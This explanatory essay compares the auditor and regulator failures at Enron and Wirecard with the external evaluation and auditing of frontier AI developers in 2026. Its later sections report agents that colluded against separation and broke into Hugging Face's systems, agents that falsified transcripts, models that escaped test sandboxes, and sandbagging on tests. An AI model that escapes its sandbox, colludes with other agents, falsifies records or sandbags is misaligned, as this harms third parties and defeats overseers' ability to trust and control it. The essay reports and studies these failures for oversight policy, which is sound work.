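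The CFA Institute counts "denial or disbelief that the claims regarding the company were true" among the failures in Germany. It also lists a January 2021 Financial Times headline according to which BaFin's head "believed" Wirecard was a victim until near the end. BETTER FINANCE (2020), a European investors' federation, regretted that ESMA had not examined how BaFin handled the newspaper's warnings. It complained that BaFin's only apparent reaction had been legal action against the Financial Times. This complaint overlooks BaFin's confidential request for an examination of the accounts.

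### Skill and staff

The CFA Institute also blames "unqualified and insufficient staffing at regulators", but ESMA gave BaFin and FREP its top grade for staff. ESMA is the better source on qualifications because it questioned both bodies and examined their work, while the CFA Institute cites press articles. However, ESMA's reviewers were mostly supervisors themselves, and even they urged FREP to reconsider its panel members' four-year contracts to reduce disruption to examinations.

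The SEC was short of staff. Elsewhere, people with the right skills were available but had little influence. At Andersen, Carl Bass objected to Enron's accounting until the firm took him off Enron matters. Barone and Todd Shipman, who covered Enron for S&P, couldn't remember whether they had ever consulted one of the agency's derivatives experts about Enron's complicated trades. Hiring more experts would not have helped much if nobody asked them or if the partners in charge could overrule them.

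### Who relied on whom

At Enron, most of the other checks depended on Andersen:

- The directors relied on Andersen's review of the deals. Company law lets directors rely on experts, provided this is reasonable in the circumstances.
- The SEC "relies entirely on private-sector auditors" to make sure accounts follow the rules, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs.
- The rating agencies relied on the audited accounts. When Senate staff asked whether they considered how aggressive a company's accounting was, they pointed to the auditors' work.
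- At least one bank analyst took comfort from the rating agencies' access to inside information.
- Many laws and contracts relied on the ratings, although the law professor Jonathan Macey told the Senate that ratings contained little that share prices did not already reflect. One study he cited found that ratings lagged prices by a full year.

In early August 2001, Enron had an unqualified audit opinion from Andersen, no public objection from the SEC, three investment-grade ratings and 13 recommendations to buy. Most of these 18 apparent approvals were not fully independent, because they relied at least partly on Andersen's. Investors also expected more of auditors than auditors did of themselves. In a survey that the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs cites, 71% of investors but only 41% of auditors regarded auditors as "public watchdogs".

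Investors underestimate the risk of fraud when they count the same judgment several times. Suppose that one company in ten is fraudulent, and that a checker approves every honest company but also one fraudulent company in five. After one approval, the chance that a company is fraudulent falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 46. Three independent approvals would lower it to about 1 in 1,100. If two of the three checkers copy the other, the chance stays at about 1 in 46, so an investor who believes all three are independent underestimates the risk by a factor of about 24.

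At Wirecard, EY relied on the trustee, the partners and its own earlier description of the business. BaFin relied on FREP's clean result on the 2014 accounts and on FREP to monitor the press. ESMA later told BaFin to start making its own assessments. FREP put off its questions about the trust accounts until KPMG had reported. EY, which had approved the cash balances for years, told BaFin that the bank confirmations were false and the cash was missing. BaFin then told prosecutors about the false confirmations on 18 June 2020.

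In Wirecard's case, the authorities also reinforced each other's suspicion of the company's critics. The prosecutors' suspicions supported BaFin's, ESMA approved the ban on short selling, and investors could take the ban as a sign that regulators trusted Wirecard. None of these steps tested whether the contracts in Singapore were genuine.

Both companies collapsed soon after their auditors changed course, which suggests that much depended on the audit opinion. In an interview with Multinational Monitor (2002), Coffee pointed out that Andersen withdrew its approval of Enron's accounts about a month before the company failed. Wirecard filed for insolvency about a week after EY refused to certify its accounts. Enron was already running out of cash, so Andersen's reversal was not the only cause of its collapse.

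Some reliance on auditors is unavoidable. The SEC could not have audited more than 17,000 companies, and a rating agency would waste effort by repeating an entire audit. But the agencies and supervisors could have asked the auditor about a few of the largest or strangest items, even where they had no power to compel an answer.

### What one shared cause does to the odds

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Even if such failures are fairly rare, they can remove most of the benefit of having several checks.

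Suppose that three checks each miss a fraud 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that in some share of cases, *c*, one cause defeats all three. In the remaining cases they work independently, and each misses with probability *q*. Then:

- each check's own miss rate is c + (1 − c)q
- the chance that all three miss is c + (1 − c)q³

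If *c* is 10% and each check's own miss rate stays at 20%, *q* must be about 11% (0.1 ÷ 0.9). All three checks then miss the fraud in about 10.1% of cases, nearly 13 times as often as independent checks would. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *c*. All the figures are illustrative.

| Cases in which one cause defeats every check | Each check's own miss rate | Three checks all miss | Four checks all miss |
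|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 20% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Assessing the checks one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each has the same 20% miss rate in every row. When the shared cause is present in 10% of cases, adding a fourth check barely helps, but halving how often that cause occurs nearly halves the risk that all the checks fail together. At Enron, another rating agency that trusted Andersen would have added very little protection.

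The calculation is simplified, because a shared cause usually weakens some checks more than others. Chanos, for example, doubted Enron's profits despite Andersen's opinion. No one knows how large *c* is for real audits. The study of Andersen's former clients estimated that normal checks miss about two thirds of misconduct at large American companies. That could mean that the checks are closely linked, or only that each is very weak. Ten independent checks that each missed 96% of frauds would together miss about two thirds of them (0.96 to the power of 10 is about 0.66).

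### Two theories of why checks fail

Coffee explains failures like Andersen's through incentives. Investors can't easily verify a company's accounts, so they trust what he calls "reputational intermediaries", such as auditors, analysts and lawyers, who stake their good name on the information. In the interview with Multinational Monitor, he said that some managers will always overstate their profits, and that the question is why these gatekeepers don't detect it. He argued that during the 1990s, gatekeepers came to expect less liability and larger benefits from going along with managers.

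Companies corrected their published accounts 270 times in 2001, up from three times in 1981, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. This increase is consistent with Coffee's theory, though better detection could also have raised the number.

Enron's fees for 2000 came to about 0.6% of Andersen's yearly revenue. If being caught would have cost Andersen one year's revenue, going along with Enron for the fee made sense only if the chance of being caught that year was below 0.6%. The fee also had to cover the cost of the work, so the true limit was lower. The partners may have thought the risk was that small. Other large audit firms survived audit failures, including Ernst & Young at Cendant and KPMG at Xerox.

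EY is harder for the theory to explain, because it accepted the trustee's letters even after Andersen's collapse. EY's partners may not have seen that collapse as a warning about weak evidence, since prosecutors had charged Andersen with obstructing justice, not with a bad audit. The theory also does little to explain the failures of supervisors, which have no clients to please. Raising gatekeepers' liability can backfire, because a firm that offers to search for fraud may face lawsuits over every fraud it misses. Coffee himself calls Enron "maddeningly idiosyncratic" and warns that the case alone can't prove a systematic failure of corporate governance.

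The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese model" of accidents also applies to supervisors. It treats each safeguard as a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces how the model developed over about ten years amid the safety debates of the 1980s and 1990s, and how John Wreathall directly influenced it.

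James Reason distinguishes active failures, the mistakes of people doing the work, from latent conditions, weaknesses that may sit in a system for years before they cause harm. EY's acceptance of the trustee's letters was an active failure, while Germany's two-tier system was a latent condition. The distinction is useful because dismissing the auditor would not have fixed the two-tier system.

At Enron, Andersen's failure helped cause the other checks to fail. Reason's latent conditions allow for this, but his Swiss cheese picture doesn't show it, so the picture can mislead readers into thinking that the holes line up by chance. It also doesn't show anyone looking for the holes, as a dishonest manager does by studying what the auditor will accept. Enron's managers did this when they backdated Raptor deals.

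The CFA Institute instead describes managers, auditors and supervisors as pillars, and says that "when one pillar fails, the system fails". If three pillars each failed independently 20% of the time, the system would fail in about 49% of cases (1 − 0.8³). If the three were independent backups, all of them would have to fail, which would happen in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). Neither model fits Enron and Wirecard exactly. The auditor was close to being a pillar in both cases, but journalists and KPMG still made progress at Wirecard while EY's approval stood.

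### Where the two cases differ

Andersen was too involved in Enron's deals to audit them independently, whereas EY's failure was that it did not check Wirecard's cash directly with the bank. A stricter rule on bank confirmations would therefore not have affected the Raptors, and separating EY's audit from its other services would not necessarily have led it to write to the bank.

Enron's accounts also revealed more to outsiders than Wirecard's did. A careful reader of Enron's annual reports could see some of the danger. Wirecard reported its cash as an ordinary balance, and a reader who doubted it needed a source inside the company or an answer from a bank to show that it was false.

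The supervisors made different mistakes. The SEC gave Enron too little attention. BaFin gave Wirecard a great deal in 2019 but directed much of its effort at the company's critics, including short sellers. More staff might have led the SEC to question Enron about its deals with its own finance chief, but could just as easily have helped BaFin investigate the short sellers faster.

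## Who checks frontier AI developers from outside in 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no equivalent of a statutory auditor. No American law yet requires OpenAI or Anthropic to let an independent outsider audit its safety work. An Illinois law will be the first to do so, starting in 2028. Outsiders gained access to several developers in 2026, but mostly by invitation, and the developer could usually limit what they saw.

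External evaluators test a developer's models or examine its safety practices. METR, a nonprofit, studies what AI models can do on their own and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. Apollo Research focuses on models that deceive. Irregular, a security company, sells tests of models' hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for their governments.

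| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Nothing |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Varies; METR takes no fee | Models, records and staff that OpenAI approves | Nothing |
| Commercial testers | The developer | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing |
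| British and American institutes | Their governments, but developers choose to take part | Taxpayers | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | The EU budget | Documents, models and source code | Access, changes to a model, fines |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | All material reasonably necessary for the audit | Access, because the law requires it |

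### Evaluators who come by invitation

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works. METR (2026) also reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about models that automate AI research. It published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could therefore see how METR's opinion had changed, which they rarely can with an audit opinion.

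METR's policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments, which keeps it outside the company-pays model, but its work still needs funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model", according to Formosa Deportiva's repost, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Commercial testers have one, but they depend on clients they could lose.

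### The promise to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same promise on 12 September.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.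 Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so Anthropic seems to have accepted less control than it wanted.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access or less freedom to publish than it gives METR. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval but will see less than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its approach to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison is too generous, because a bank doesn't choose its examiner and can't dismiss her.

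Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs and rules out holding equity in the developer. Its arrangement with Accenture is harder to reconcile with that aim, because Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluation work and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Accenture is far too large to depend on income from Anthropic, but Andersen failed as Enron's auditor even though it didn't depend on income from Enron.

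OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds its own:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
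- Transluce, a research lab, spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, looks for problems during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's contract gives it some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

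However, the assessors can't move around the company as freely as employees can. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) recounts that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

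Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised, and given its terms, he is right. Access to Slack matters because internal messages can reveal what formal reports leave out. Congress learned that Andersen's partners had debated dropping Enron from an internal email, not from the signed audit opinion.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If that is true, assessors who depend on interviews will learn less.

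The prospect of being bought could also compromise Goodfire's independence. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator whose owners could sell it to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if the evaluator charges no fee.

In September, OpenAI set out principles for its assessors that include time to fix problems before a report appears, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that OpenAI's safeguards don't work, because people who rely on them may want to know at once.

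### Government institutes

The British and American institutes don't need developers' money, but they can't force a developer to hand over a model, so they rely on consent. CAISI, the American institute, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and Microsoft signed a similar one with the British institute, according to the newsletter Superintelligence.

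In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers may decline to take part. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the White House to publish the framework for these reviews. While the framework is confidential, the public can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether a developer released one against the reviewers' advice.

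### Three outsiders at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was an early test of these arrangements. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (copies of a model that each carry out a task over many steps) broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI let in METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, to investigate.

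Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, 18 days after the attack began. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The three took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

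The terms left OpenAI in control of a good deal:

- It set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July.
- The investigation excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's planned remedies.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators could usually say where it had done so.

One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigators could not pursue this because it was outside their scope. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that people conducting such an investigation should be able to interview staff, rerun the models and search the training data.

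OpenAI also supplied nearly all the evidence. It attested that the roughly 1,300 transcripts it handed over were unredacted, and the investigators saw nothing to contradict this, though they found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Nobody could read so much material in six days, so Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors and could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

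Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But even an evaluator that refuses all fees can depend on the company it examines, because it needs to be invited back.

OpenAI deserves some credit. No law required it to give outside investigators access, and it provided a fuller set of transcripts after they complained about gaps. This produced a detailed public account of a serious failure within seven weeks, whereas FREP took sixteen months to tell Wirecard that it had found errors.

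The Federal Trade Commission has since opened an inquiry into AI developers, and California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the Hugging Face incident one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim, but a lawsuit can force OpenAI to produce documents that METR could only ask for.

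### When the test causes the harm

Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents. According to Tom's Guide, Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity test environments that should have had no connection to it, then got into outside organisations' real systems. Wijk and colleagues also refer to an incident report from the British institute about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

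A faulty test of a model's hacking skills can directly harm third parties, whereas a poor financial audit may miss a fraud but doesn't usually cause such harm itself. If several developers hire the same contractor to run these tests, one wrong setting could cause incidents at all of them. That would be a common-cause failure even if each developer took different precautions.

The investigations are similarly concentrated. METR helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, is now examining Anthropic's incidents, and has staff or agreements for assessments at both companies. Its experience probably makes it better at each job, but a mistake in its methods could affect how outsiders see two leading developers at once, much as Andersen's opinion affected nearly everyone who judged Enron.

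### What the laws require

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. A large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as one, if that is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI's remark that embedded evaluation lacks standards suggests that developers and auditors still have to work out many of those practices.

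The law bars the auditor from having any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing a more lenient auditor the following year.

Auditors get better access than in most of the voluntary arrangements. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form. The public will get a summary and a redacted report, which must appear within 30 days, according to the software distributor Carahsoft.

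The auditor checks compliance, mainly with the developer's own framework for managing catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must describe any failure to comply. But an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework, so a clean audit won't mean a model is safe.

SB 315 also requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously. Developers must update the reporting employee every month and summarise the reports for their directors every quarter. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions and requires no independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's existing law on frontier developers doesn't require independent audits either.

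California chose to regulate the checkers first. Two laws signed in 2026 set rules for them without obliging frontier developers to hire one:

- SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Government Operations Agency will run it, according to Senator McNerney's office.
- AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reports.

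An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a separate commission to write the standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law gives that work to an agency with many other duties.

On paper, the European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's experts differ from the Illinois auditors and from everyone OpenAI has let in because the developer doesn't choose them.

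### The accord and the three lines

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the team and the auditor or evaluator. The government doesn't appoint the auditor or prescribe a method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so the developers being examined will help decide what counts as good practice.

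The accord resembles a proposal in Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Schuett applies the three lines model to AI developers, with researchers and product teams as the first line. He places external auditors outside all three lines, as an additional source of assurance.

The accord's first two layers roughly match Schuett's first two lines, but it puts an external auditor where Schuett puts internal audit. A developer could therefore comply with the accord without having any internal auditors. An external auditor on a six-week assignment might then be the first independent person to look for what the developer's own teams had missed.

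## Which lessons carry over to external AI oversight

The lesson from Enron and Wirecard that carries over best is that outside checkers need evidence the company hasn't picked for them. Changing who pays them should help too, but probably less than in finance, because AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. The biggest obstacle, which had no equivalent in either case, is that there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe. EY could have checked Wirecard's cash by writing to a bank.

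### Payment and access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of frontier developers by independent outsiders. Some of its authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from the plan. The paper presents Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. That wasn't the problem at Andersen or EY, since neither firm as a whole depended on Enron or Wirecard.

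AI auditors may depend more on individual clients for their fees than financial auditors do. Rules in other fields typically treat an auditor's independence as at risk once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor with six equally large clients and no other business would get nearly 17% from each. It would need ten such clients to get down to 10%, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it.

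The evidence against letting clients choose who checks them is fairly strong. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on audits in many industries and found problems with this arrangement in several of them. Car owners, for example, tend to abandon emissions testers who fail their cars. Early AI audits had this weakness too. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently test its models or data. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

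AI evaluators paid from a common fund would also need a legal right of access to a developer's unreleased models to be independent of that developer. If Andersen had dropped Enron, it could have audited another company, and the law would have required that company to open its books. But an evaluator that loses access to a developer's unreleased models can't test them. Even the unpaid investigators of the Hugging Face incident worried about discouraging future invitations.

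### When everyone relies on the same audit

Brundage and colleagues expect businesses, government agencies and insurers to rely on shared audits instead of examining each model themselves. They count this as a benefit, and it would save a lot of duplicated work, but it would also recreate Enron's problem of too many checks depending on one auditor. If an auditor wrongly cleared a model, an insurer might charge too little to cover it, and a hospital might take the low premium as further evidence that the model was safe.

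Their main remedy is a scale of four assurance levels that shows readers how much the auditor took on trust. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026.

| Level | Length | What it can find | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Safety rules that exist only on paper | $300,000–$600,000 |
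| 2 | Several months or more | Cherry-picked test results; careless safety work | Secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

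On this scale, an auditor would need level 3 to reliably catch a company that lies as Wirecard did. But a single letter to the bank would have been enough to expose Wirecard's lie, so auditors at lower levels should still look for the few facts they can check without the developer's help. If a developer rents its computing power, for example, the cloud provider's billing records could reveal a large training run that the developer hadn't mentioned.

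An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. Developers keep many versions, including internal models with broader permissions than the public product, and an auditor who sees only the public version may miss the riskiest one. FREP made a similar mistake when it examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts but left out the receivables.

### Unclear remits and national champions

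Frontier AI developers fit the remits of existing supervisors even less well than Wirecard did. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approves medical devices that use AI, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes of self-driving cars, but both deal with particular products. If a developer uses a general-purpose model only internally, these agencies have no product to examine, even if it's the company's most capable model. Legal gaps therefore matter more in AI oversight than they did at Enron.

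AI supervisors may also be reluctant to damage a company their government is proud of, as BaFin may have been with Wirecard. In January 2025 the Trump administration told American agencies to review earlier AI measures for conflicts with the country's leadership in AI, according to an updated version of *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Those instructions give officials a reason to be lenient with a leading developer.

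An unfavorable finding might do less damage to an AI company, though. A junk credit rating could have bankrupted Enron, but an auditor who finds a dangerous flaw before a model's release can ask the developer to fix it or delay, and the company will usually survive. That should make bad news easier to deliver, but only if the audit comes early enough. Once thousands of businesses depend on a model, withdrawing it does much more damage.

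### How far AI differs from accounting

Fraud requires someone who knows the truth and hides it, but an AI developer may sincerely believe that an unsafe model is safe. Outside checks are stronger here than in finance in that an honest developer has no reason to forge evidence, so even the cheaper audits can catch its mistakes. They are weaker in that no outsider holds the right answer, as the bank in Singapore did for Wirecard, and no employee can report a danger that nobody has noticed. Outside auditors may also share the developer's mistake if they learned the same methods. Fraud and error aren't always easy to separate, since a safety team under pressure to meet a release date can stop testing too early without lying.

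The lack of an agreed measure makes outside checks much weaker. Hadfield and Clark contrast AI rules with Canada's rule for soft toys. A doll fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the fire then spreads 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No rule defines a safe AI model so precisely. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, companies mostly set their own goals and document how they pursue them. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but failing to find a problem doesn't show that it's safe, because a better tester might have found one.

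Auditors can still verify some claims about AI with confidence. They can check whether customers get the same model the developer tested, whether the developer ran the tests it reported, and whether it followed its own rules before release. They can also repeat a test on a model thousands of times, whereas no accountant could rerun a year of Enron's trading. For claims like these, outside checks could be stronger than a financial audit.

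AI auditors also lack the established standards and licensed profession that accountants have, which makes it easier for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. The lack of licensing probably matters less, since Andersen and EY were fully licensed, and Raji and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the licensing requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference to their quality. There is better evidence that training helps. Food inspectors observing the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

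Outside checks are weaker for AI than in finance because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a bank balance doesn't change when an auditor asks about it. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Human organisations also change their behaviour under inspection. Patients in English hospitals, for example, reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. Inspectors can respond by arriving unannounced, but a model that gets better at recognising tests may be harder to surprise. Auditors can look for sandbagging in a model's internal workings and compare test results with records of ordinary use, but few outsiders had access to either in January 2026.

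Some AI disasters might also be impossible to repair. After Enron, Congress could still protect future investors. Similarly, the United States required approval of new medicines only after a poisonous one killed more than 100 people in 1937. But if an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, a later law could not undo the deaths. The threat of lawsuits also deters developers less when the possible damage far exceeds what they could pay. Outside checks on AI therefore have less room to improve through failure, which is a good reason to investigate near misses and spend more on checks before a disaster.

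### The people who raise doubts

Few critics of AI developers can afford a long legal fight. Short sellers have less of a role than in finance, because many frontier developers were still private in January 2026 and investors can't easily bet against a company whose shares don't trade on an exchange. The remaining critics are mostly employees, academics, journalists and nonprofits, who gain little money from being right.

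Developers have several ways to keep employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's equity.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not use contracts or retaliation to stop them from reporting catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or managers within the company. Someone who comes across a danger while doing another job, as Sherron Watkins did at Enron, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't cover tips to journalists, although that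 is how Wirecard's whistleblowers reached the public.

Legal protection alone may not be enough, since American employees seem to have responded more to rewards. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for revealing hidden computing power, but only as part of a level 4 audit.

Technology companies have also taken legal action against outside critics. Raji and colleagues recount that New York University researchers received a cease-and-desist demand while studying Facebook's advertising, and that the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. In 2025, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project, to find out whether Musk was backing them. Both groups denied that he funded them. A company in a lawsuit may legitimately ask who funds its opponents, but as with Wirecard's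 short sellers, the answer doesn't show whether their criticism is correct. Answering a subpoena can also be expensive for a small nonprofit.

Researchers who test AI products without permission also risk lawsuits or the loss of their accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects them from both if they act in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise this in their terms of service without waiting for a law. The conditions are sensible, because a criminal can also claim to be doing research. But a court might decide only afterwards whether a researcher had met them, so cautious researchers may still decide not to test. The proposal also wouldn't help a nonprofit that is subpoenaed over its political campaigning.

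### Where the proposals disagree

One disagreement is over how much auditing governments should do themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive, and claims were expensive to verify. For example, they did much more in aviation than for radio devices. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check governance and security and run simpler tests.

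The study shows who audits these industries, but not which arrangement works best. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors for most of the work because governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with new models. The Wirecard case doesn't settle whether public or private oversight is better, since both BaFin, a public regulator, and EY, a private auditor, missed the fraud.

Raji and colleagues want a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay the auditor. They would also give access to law firms, journalists and public interest groups, because academics may prefer questions that lead to publishable papers. Brundage and colleagues don't yet back any particular way of paying auditors, although their level 3 requires the money to come from someone other than the developer. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. So far, neither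 the Illinois law nor the White House accord gives the government a role in choosing the auditor.

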